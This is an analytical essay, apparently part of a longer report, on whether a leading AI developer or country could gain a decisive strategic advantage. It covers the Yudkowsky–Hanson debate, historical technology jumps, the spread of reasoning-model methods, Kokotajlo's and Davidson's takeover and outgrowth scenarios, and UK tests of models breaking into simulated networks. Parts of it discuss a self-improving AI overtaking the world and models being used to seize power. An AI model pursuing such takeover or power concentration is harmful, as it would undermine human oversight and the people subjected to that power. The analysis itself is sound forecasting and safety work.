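METR's findings imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose a follower using the best public models progresses 1.4 times as fast. Keeping a better model private for three and a half months would then gain the leader about one month of progress at the pace without AI, which is hard to detect on the index. If the private model made the leader's progress five times as fast and public models made the follower's only 1.7 times as fast, the same delay would gain the leader almost a year.

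Releasing the model lets the follower speed up too, but the leader keeps the progress it has already made. If the leader has an even better private model by then, as OpenAI did within days of releasing Astra, the gap can keep growing across successive releases.

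## Could one breakthrough put a developer far ahead?

It could, if the breakthrough greatly improved capability and rivals were slow to copy it. Suppose two developers are level, each gaining 14 index points a year, and one finds a method worth another 14 points. That puts it a year ahead. If its rival has the same method four months later, the lead lasts only those four months. If the rival never gets it, the rival stays a year behind, even though the rest of its research is just as fast. A method worth two points would leave the rival only about seven weeks behind, even if the rival never got it.

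### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones?

The best-known argument about this began in 2008 between two bloggers, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a single project might find a few deep insights, build an AI that could improve itself, and overtake the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson thought this was possible but unlikely.

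Hanson's first example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the world to the mouse, video conferencing and email in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding within a few years, whereas he should have left everyone else behind if better tools help people build better tools. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson (2008) concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had hardly sped up Engelbart's own engineering, so the gains never compounded.

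Yudkowsky believed that intelligence depends mostly on a mind's basic design. In a 2011 debate he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as important as the mathematics of cause and effect. He argued that a small change in design can matter enormously, since chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans but play no part in the economy. Hanson replied that humans owe most of their power to the knowledge they have built up and shared since they acquired language. He compared a mind to New York, saying that few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert.

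They also disagreed about whether AI projects could copy each other's improvements. Projects in 2008 had very different designs, so Yudkowsky compared them to species, which can't share genes, and expected improvements to stay within the project that made them. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, which would make it easy for competitors to borrow from each other.

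So far Hanson has been closer to the truth about copying. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a GPT-4-era review of both men's predictions, notes that the field has largely settled on one design, the Transformer, and that an improvement to it helps almost everyone. The review also favors Hanson on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, was a dead end; Hanson had thought it promising. Hanson has also done badly on timing. In 2019 he still thought AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

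Some commenters on the review dispute the verdict on copying. One correctly argues that two language models can't exchange what they know except by training one on the other's outputs. But a developer can learn a lot from outputs alone through this kind of training, called distillation.

The size of the jumps is harder to settle. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without using any human games and played better than earlier versions that had used them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that good design can make centuries of human knowledge unnecessary. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that one big gain is weak evidence of how often big gains happen, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence about earthquakes in general, though two in a row would impress him more.

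Hanson also proposed a test. If AI progress is unusually "lumpy," with more of its value in a few large advances, then citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Citations are distributed almost the same way in most fields, and he expected machine learning to be no different. The test is rather weak because, as Hanson acknowledged, citations might reflect a paper's rank in its field instead of the size of its advance, and a method that a company keeps secret gets no citations.

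A jump also matters more if it improves many abilities at once. Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that separate, specialized AI services could do most work. If they did, a breakthrough in translation would put its owner ahead only in translation. One critic, Rohin Shah, expected a single general system to do better at most tasks once someone could build it. General models have since taken over much of this work, so an advance in reasoning can improve mathematics, programming and science together.

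### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and measured each by how many years of progress at the earlier pace it was worth. For example, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT over about a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is about 11 more doublings. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years, close to the 6,000 that Grace (2015) gives.

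The researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. Five more were each clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 may have been jumps, but the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the largest jumps. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because people had suggested many of the trends for seeming to contain one. Even so, only about 14% of the progress in an average trend came from large, clear jumps.

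Several of the jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, and AI Impacts (2015) counts it as 351 years of progress in the speed of delivering military payloads. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed didn't count on this route until they could fly far enough to cross. A commenter on Hanson's blog points out that many of the small improvements behind the atomic bomb likewise produced no explosion until someone put them all together. So even if Hanson is right that innovations are mostly small, they could still lead to sudden jumps in what people can do.

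Jumps were also much more common in particular product features, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. Grace counted 4.6 per trend for these features and 0.7 for everything else. Many of these jumps brought little benefit to the products' owners. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was vastly faster than a ship for short messages but would have been slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

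A jump in a measure also doesn't necessarily bring a lasting monopoly. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, even though they were a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier pace. In 1986, a surprising discovery in superconductors set off a rush of research into similar materials. The record temperature at which a material could carry electricity without resistance rose from about 30 kelvin to 125 by 1988. The discovery sped up the whole field, which fits a wider pattern in Grace's data. Progress sharply changed pace in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change came with a jump.

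The study included two AI trends, and neither had a large jump. AlexNet, the program that started the boom in neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image labeling. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

OpenAI's o1 was a smaller jump than AlexNet by this measure. When it came out in December 2024, it scored 7.5 index points above any other company's best model. Before reasoning models, the frontier had gained about six points a year, so o1's lead was worth about 15 months of progress at the old pace. But like many of the historical jumps, it came with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

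### How the secret of reasoning models got out

Reasoning models are the best recent test of whether a developer can keep a breakthrough to itself. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, it said the gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer, and it published a few complete examples of that reasoning. It kept the training problems, the scoring rules and the rest of the training method secret.

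Outsiders had to guess how it worked. Many thought o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, as Go programs do, or that a second model graded every step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither had worked well for it. Its successful method was simpler:

1. Take a pretrained model and have it write several answers to the same mathematics or programming problem.
2. Check the final answers automatically, and give each one a reward, r.
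3. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely, then repeat with new problems.

The strength of the adjustment for each answer is

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If four of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. The model learns to do more of whatever led to the right answers, without a person showing it how to reason. In DeepSeek's first experiment, the share of problems the model solved on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 16% to 71%.

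DeepSeek had published this procedure in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. It therefore already had the main technique for building a reasoning model, and OpenAI's announcement showed that taking the procedure much further would be worthwhile. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's and the full DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Moonshot described a similar method the same week.

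The extra training was also cheap. DeepSeek later put its cost at about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the final training run of the underlying model. Text written by OpenAI's models may have helped too, since DeepSeek acknowledged that its pretraining data included web pages containing it. But the experiment shows that a developer could get most of the gain without worked solutions from another model.

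The method also has a threshold, because the model learns nothing when all 16 answers are wrong and get the same reward. Reinforcement learning became this useful only once pretrained models could already solve some hard problems, and by 2024 several developers had such models. A jump that comes from crossing a threshold is probably easy for rivals to copy if they are close to it too.

But four months may understate how long OpenAI was ahead. In November 2023, journalists reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q\*, which could solve simple mathematics problems. Later reports said it led to o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI had at least an early version of the idea 14 months before DeepSeek released R1. Despite the early leak of the project's name, rivals caught up only after OpenAI had shown what the method could do.

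### Why GPT-4 was harder to match

GPT-4 led for about a year, over three times as long as o1, according to Epoch AI. Yet its basic method was much better known than o1's. Other developers already knew how to train a large Transformer on a huge amount of text, although OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training data.

The difficulty was doing it on that scale. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That is hundreds of times what DeepSeek spent on the last stages of R1. A rival had to raise the money, get thousands of scarce chips and learn to keep them working together for months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so counting from the end of training, it was about 18 months before anyone else had a better model.

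Scale may not fully explain GPT-4's lead. Some rivals had put little effort into products like ChatGPT until it succeeded in late 2022, so part of the lead came from their late start. Today, a breakthrough that needed $100 million of computing would hardly protect OpenAI from Google, Anthropic or Meta, which can all easily afford that much.

### What would be hard to copy?

A breakthrough that worked only in training runs few developers could afford would be hard to copy, even if rivals knew exactly how it worked. But the five largest American developers have roughly similar amounts of compute, so such a breakthrough would mostly widen their lead over Chinese developers and universities.

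A breakthrough would also be harder to copy if the method left little trace in the model's outputs. Reasoning left a clear trace because a student model can learn directly from worked solutions. But a better way of choosing training data might only make the model cheaper to train or its answers more accurate. A rival could copy those answers, but it would have to do so again with every new model because it still wouldn't know the method.

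Deep insights are hard to protect because employees can take a method to a rival even if outputs don't reveal it. An employee can explain an idea like "reward the right answers and let the model think for longer" in one sentence, but would find it much harder to pass on thousands of small improvements to data, software and chips. The kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky expected could therefore produce a large jump but leak easily. The most durable leads might come from the small innovations Hanson emphasized, if a company stopped sharing them.

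A method is easiest to keep secret when nobody outside the company has seen its results. Hanson pointed out that if an AI needed two years to overtake the world and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of." OpenAI's experience with Q\* suggests that a large company can hide a method for about a year, but probably can't hide that it is working on something important.

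### Would continual learning stay with one company?

Researchers often name continual learning as an ability that AI still lacks. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends. They can keep notes, but a model that has worked for a company for a year hasn't become more skilled in the way an employee would. According to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that developers can't get a continual learner from a system trained to imitate. If so, continual learning could require a breakthrough. The same reader suggests that if making models bigger stopped working, the leading developers could all turn to research, and several might then find the answer at about the same time.

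The method might spread as fast as reasoning did, but unlike with reasoning, the model would keep gaining knowledge that wasn't in any paper. Suppose a rival gets the method eight months late, and both companies' models then gain experience at the same rate. One month after the rival starts, the leader has nine times as much experience. After a year it has 1.7 times as much, and after two years 1.3 times, so the advantage fades, but slowly. If the leader's model instead learns twice as fast because it has twice as many customers, it will always have at least twice as much experience as the rival's.

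In that case the most valuable knowledge could be content, as Hanson argued, but stay within one company, as Yudkowsky expected. The lead might still not become very large. The later months of experience probably teach less than the early ones, and rivals could distill much of what the model had learned. Many customers would also refuse to let a model use what it learned from them to help their competitors.

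Another candidate is a method that needs far less computation. Yudkowsky once estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts. A developer that found such a method would be far ahead at first, but having more chips would not protect its lead once the method leaked. Small companies could then use it too, and the current leaders might lose their advantage altogether.

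### What if AI makes the discoveries?

AI systems have already solved famous open problems in mathematics. If they become as good at finding new training methods, breakthroughs will come more often, but rivals with similar systems will also rediscover them sooner. The effect on a lead depends on how many breakthroughs the leader has to itself at a given time:

average number held alone = breakthroughs per year × years until rivals have each one

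Suppose the leader makes one important discovery a year and rivals need four months to match it, two to work out the method and two to train a model with it. The table shows what happens if automation makes research three times as fast.

| Case | Discoveries per year | Months until rivals match each one | Average number held alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Research and training speed up for everyone | 3 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
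| Research speeds up for everyone, but training doesn't | 3 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 3 | 4 | 1 |

If everything speeds up equally, the leader is no further ahead on average, but first place changes hands more often. The lead grows when training runs still take as long as before, and it grows most when rivals lack equally good AI researchers.

Current AI systems may be more useful for reproducing a competitor's breakthrough than for making a new one. When a competitor shows a new ability, a follower knows that the ability is possible and can test whether its own model has it. This is similar to an open problem in mathematics, which comes with a precise statement of what would count as a solution. DeepSeek's staff had to try tree search and step-by-step grading before giving up on both. Automated researchers could test many more guesses like these at once, if the follower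 had enough chips. The leader has to decide what is worth looking for in the first place, and models are still poor at that.

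## How large must a lead be to be decisive?

A lead is decisive if its holder can do enough with it before anyone catches up, and Nick Bostrom's standard for "enough" is very high. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination." The project doesn't have to use that power, or even want it. RAND's economic definition requires only a gap that the follower can no longer close.

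Bostrom thought a decisive advantage was more likely if takeoff was fast. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Katja Grace summarizes his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In past technology races, the leading projects were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, and if it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. If its length is somewhere in between, a rival may start before the leader finishes but still be far weaker when the leader does, because progress is fastest near the end.

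In August 2026 OpenAI was about two months behind Anthropic, and Chinese developers have averaged seven months behind American ones. If those lags held, a takeoff shorter than seven months would let the United States finish before China began, but it would have to be shorter than two months for one company to finish before its closest rival began.

Even then, the leader might not have the advantage Bostrom described. Grace points out that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity without making anyone dominant, if its copies worked for different owners. OpenAI's customers, for example, use GPT-6.2 Astra for many unrelated and sometimes opposed purposes, so OpenAI doesn't gain its customers' combined power.

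The AI researcher Paul Christiano contributed an opposing view to Grace's page. He argued that new technologies usually spread to everyone because their inventors make more money by selling them, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which would make it as productive as a $10 trillion economy. The jump could be smaller today because the teams are much bigger. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute this year, and a 200-fold increase from there would reach $10 trillion.

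### Can a lead of ordinary length be enough?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that nobody needs a sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and reasoned as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution began, a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world.
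2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to somewhere between three years and four months.
3. Technology projects often have leads that long, and an AI project might keep one for several years.

By this arithmetic, America's seven-month lead over China would be decisive if progress became about 50 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

Kokotajlo supported the first step with an analogy to chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that several times the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Navies are his best example, since the finest fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He also imagined the whole of 1939 Germany appearing in 1910 and fighting everyone. This example is weaker than it looks, because Germany would have brought its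 factories but not the foreign suppliers they depended on.

Kokotajlo argued that a project can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. The usual objection to the third step is that no project could innovate that fast. Suppose other people publish 100 ideas a year, the leader finds 12 more and keeps them secret, and its closest rival does the same with ten. The leader then has 112 new ideas and the rival has 110, so the leader pulls ahead despite making only a small share of the discoveries. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage this way.

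In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo concluded that this part of his argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone's progress speeds up, the same number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead in time.

Suppose the leader starts one year ahead, and then the whole field becomes 30 times as fast. Each year, the leader now makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 years at the old pace. If 90% of that comes from public discoveries, its rival gets 27 of those years too, and the lead grows by at most three. After a year the leader is four years ahead at the old pace, but that is about seven weeks of progress at the new one. Building a lead of 30 old-pace years would take almost ten years.

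The result depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress is private. If 30% were secret instead of 10%, the leader would need only a little over three years. This fits Kokotajlo's revised guess that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage.

He still believes the first two steps, and thinks secrets may be easier to keep than in the past. Britain failed to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading, but it had to guard an entire economy for decades. An AI company might have to guard only one organization for a year or two. Spies and disloyal employees would also still work at a human pace if AI sped up research, although AI systems that are good at hacking could make spying much faster.

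Christiano's disagreement was narrower than it first seemed. He accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could take control of it through lobbying and activism, helped by better technology.

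### Outgrowing the world without a war

A country might also become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, if two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output directly into more workers, so a bigger economy may grow at a higher rate. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

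Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and is growing at 10% a year, while everyone else forms one bloc with the remaining 40%. If the two sides don't trade or copy each other, the equation gives these results:

| Year | Leader's share of world output | Time until the leader's output next doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5 years |
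| 5 | 67% | 2.5 years |
| 7.5 | 75% | 15 months |
| 9 | 86% | 6 months |
| 9.9 | 98% | 18 days |

Output becomes infinite in year 10, so physical limits would have to stop this growth before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

The leader also has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so if the rest of the world traded freely, it would outgrow the United States. Davidson thinks the United States could still get past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take America's to about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already have more than half.

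No country is self-sufficient, and making advanced chips takes suppliers all over the world, so cutting off trade would be expensive. In one of Davidson's examples, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level, which leaves the leader's share of world output unchanged. He thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy would soon be doubling every few months. He also thinks it might not have to, since threatening to cut off trade could get it better terms of trade.

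Davidson finds copying a much more serious problem. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in a German factory, and then Germany would have the robots and know how to make more. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

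A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could keep its advantage after its technology had spread. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of those resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

This all ignores the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a large enough head start, but only if nobody attacked or blockaded it. That seems doubtful if other countries can see that they are becoming irrelevant.

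### From better AI to actual power

In "The Free World Must Prevail," from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects better AI to turn into military power quickly. Automated scientists would solve robotics, robots would build more robot factories, and the leader could soon have billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. He thinks older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

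How fast a company can multiply its factories matters at least as much as how good its AI is. Davidson considers a single company trying to outgrow the rest of the world. It starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against everyone else's $400 trillion, and has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If its equipment doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion and succeeds. If doubling takes a year, it ends with $1.7 trillion. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work, but he now thinks faster growth is more plausible if the AI has first improved itself a great deal.

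The same arithmetic applies to countries. If factories double every year, a country that starts seven months after an otherwise equal rival has two-thirds as many, which is a disadvantage in a war but not a hopeless one. If they double every month, the same delay leaves it with less than 1% as many.

A lead can survive long delays. If a weapons factory takes two years to build, a country that starts six months earlier also finishes six months earlier. But the rival can see the factory going up and has two years to respond, by starting its own factory before the design is ready or by threatening to attack. The leader can hide a small project more easily, but a weapon nobody knows about can't deter anyone, and a secret product earns no money. Grace suggests that a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to hoard it in the hope of seizing power, because most of its value came from other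 people using it.

A company also has no army. Christiano thought a government was more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets than the company was to seize the world's. A government may not notice the company's dominance in time, or may depend on the company too much to act against it. But if a government takes control, the country gains the company's lead and can back it with its army and factories.

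### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American monopoly lasted seven times as long as the average AI lead over China. The monopoly helped end the war with Japan but did not give the United States world domination. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

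Much of the explanation is that the United States was slow to turn its invention into usable force. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. It had no long-range missiles, so its bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defenses. Atomic bombs could destroy cities but couldn't occupy territory, and the Soviet Union had a very large army in Europe.

Readers of Grace's summary disagree about whether an early attack would have worked. One thinks the United States could have struck with its few bombs and built more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its land, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it. The United States never tried, so its monopoly is better evidence that a country may choose not to use a large lead than that it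 couldn't have done so.

An AI lead could be more dangerous than the American nuclear lead was. AI can speed up AI research, whereas atomic bombs didn't help physicists design better bombs. AI can also run factories, improve defenses, spy and persuade, so its owner might gain control without killing millions of people, while a bomb is useful only for destruction and threats. And a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model at once, but the United States needed years to make enough plutonium and uranium for a large arsenal.

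In other ways the nuclear lead was stronger. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and, as Kokotajlo notes, still needed four years to build a bomb. It had to build reactors and processing plants, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run it as soon as they have the chips. The United States also had no nuclear-armed rival in 1945, but any country that tried to dominate the world with AI today would face several.

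### When a few months are all or nothing

Hacking doesn't require factories, so a lead in AI can turn into power faster there than almost anywhere else. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports a test on its hardest simulated company network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in July, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

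Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network with a security company and expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

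The conditions favored the models. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Human defenders might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. Succeeding in all 11 runs is also compatible with a true success rate of only about 76%, though even that would be far higher than the rate of a model that never succeeded.

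Other tests show a more gradual improvement between the same generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the average success rate in realistic attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On separate tasks using real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39% at the "hard" level, and neither model solved any tasks at the highest level. Over a long attack, moderate gains like these can add up to the difference between failure and success.

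The British test compares an OpenAI model with its own predecessor, so it doesn't measure OpenAI's lead over other companies, whose models the institute also plans to test. An earlier test suggests roughly how long such a lead lasts. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a smaller, weakly defended network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was the second. The Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded in July, though only once in ten attempts. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in being able to do this at all therefore lasted only weeks, and within about three months its lead over China was in how reliably its model succeeded.

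Defenders can also use that time. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month. If an attacker waits to build up an advantage, the flaws it planned to use may have been fixed by the time it acts.

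But defenders are at a disadvantage for now. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an official at the same agency argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Many organizations haven't even fixed old security problems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that recent attackers have often used cheap open models and haven't exploited any new kinds of weakness. Attackers evidently don't need a lead in AI to do damage, though taking control of a well-defended country would be far harder than robbing a careless company.

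### Deterrence, sabotage and alliances

Nuclear deterrence would probably limit the advantage of even a very large lead, because the leader would have to stop almost every weapon. If a rival launched 500 warheads and the leader's defenses stopped 99% of them, five would still get through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 500, the defenses would need a 99.98% chance of stopping each one. AI might make that possible by improving interceptors or finding hidden launchers, but the leader couldn't safely test the whole system beforehand. A rival that saw its deterrent about to fail might also launch its weapons while they could still get through.

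Deterrence is much less useful against an opponent that doesn't attack. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a fall in its share of world output from 20% to 18%, and there might never be a clear moment to make the threat. Davidson's peaceful route is therefore harder to deter than conquest. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't help against a company that quietly gained control of its own government.

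A rival could try sabotage earlier than that. One of Grace's readers suggests a raid like Operation Opera, in which Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981. Large data centers are hard to hide and easy to damage, but bombing one in a nuclear-armed country would risk a war. A cyberattack would be less risky but might achieve less. The July break-in at OpenAI delayed some of its training by only two weeks, while a follower like the one in Gan's model would need 12 months to catch up.

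RAND found that a follower gains much more by intervening while the economic gap is still small. But a small gap looks just like the temporary leads that AI companies have had for years. A government that waited for proof that the lead would last would probably act too late, and one that acted early might start a conflict over a lead that would have vanished anyway.

Alliances would restrain a leading company more than they would restrain the United States. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used two and a half times as much compute as OpenAI. The United States, however, has about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, so a coalition of every other country would have less than 40% as much. Any coalition would also have to share its secrets among many members while keeping them from the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than agreeing on a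 trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people working closely together.

The leader can find allies too. Grace's readers discuss the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions. The Spaniards had better weapons and brought diseases that killed many of their opponents, but they also had many local allies who wanted to be rid of their rulers. An AI leader might likewise gain support by offering weaker countries access to its models.

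Those countries would have reason to be wary of joining the leading bloc, because they could later be left behind by other members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can trade among themselves and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises might reassure a country that was deciding whether to join. A single country wouldn't have this problem, because its government could stop any part of the economy from breaking away.

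## How can one forecast whether parity will last?

A forecaster can extrapolate recent lags, measure how long past leads lasted, model the race with equations, or consult experts and betting markets. All four methods are hard to use until the question is precise, because "Who is ahead?" can have several correct answers on the same day.

In October 2026, the leading AI company depended on the ranking used. The investor Benaich reports in *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026) that Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index, while Google led the Arena leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index. The number of contenders is also unclear. Metaculus, a forecasting site, showed a crowd estimate of 5.6 "frontier AI labs" for the end of 2025, but Benaich counted only three in October 2026.

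### Writing a question that can be scored

On prediction markets such as Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if something happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Whoever writes the question has to settle many details in advance. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), one Kalshi contract pays out on the company with the best coding average on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026, and later corrections to the scores don't count.

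Even under these rules, a model can win without any contract paying out. In August, Smaug-Agentic, which the company Abacus.AI made by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked fifth, and Kimi K3 itself ranked ninth. Kalshi offers no contract on Abacus.AI, so if Smaug-Agentic won, even Moonshot's contract would be worthless.

An index can also change before the question closes. Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method in November (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, enough to reverse the order of two close leaders. Tim H (2026) describes another problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A perfect score implies unlimited ability under Epoch AI's formula, so the calculation has to treat it as slightly less than perfect. On a test as steep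 as ARC-AGI, counting a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% would raise the implied ability by about 11 points. The effect on the whole index is much smaller because the index combines dozens of tests, but more models now get perfect scores.

The new method does make it easier to define a lead. Epoch AI can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being better than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being better than Claude Fable 5.1. A forecasting question could require a probability of at least 90%, so that a half-point lead wouldn't count.

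A forecasting question should also require the lead to last. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at the average pace. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found the two models roughly level. A question based only on the scores on 10 November would have resolved as a substantial lead.

With these problems in mind, a reasonable question might be:

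*Will one company's best public model score at least seven points more than any other company's on the Epoch Capabilities Index on the first day of every month from July to December 2027?*

The rules would add that:

- only models the public can use count, and a retrained model belongs to whoever trained the original
- the scores are the ones Epoch AI shows on each date, whatever it changes later
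- the question is void if Epoch AI stops publishing the index or changes its scale.

Seven points is half a year of average progress. OpenAI's o1 passed that threshold in December 2024 but would have failed the second or third monthly check, after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

The same question about internal models would be more interesting, but nobody could score it unless companies published the results and the dates of first use.

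### Extending past lags

The easiest forecast assumes that lags will stay as they are. If the Chinese lag stays at its average of seven months, a Chinese developer will match Claude Fable 5.2 around June 2027. Past lags have ranged from four to 14 months, which would put the match between March 2027 and January 2028.

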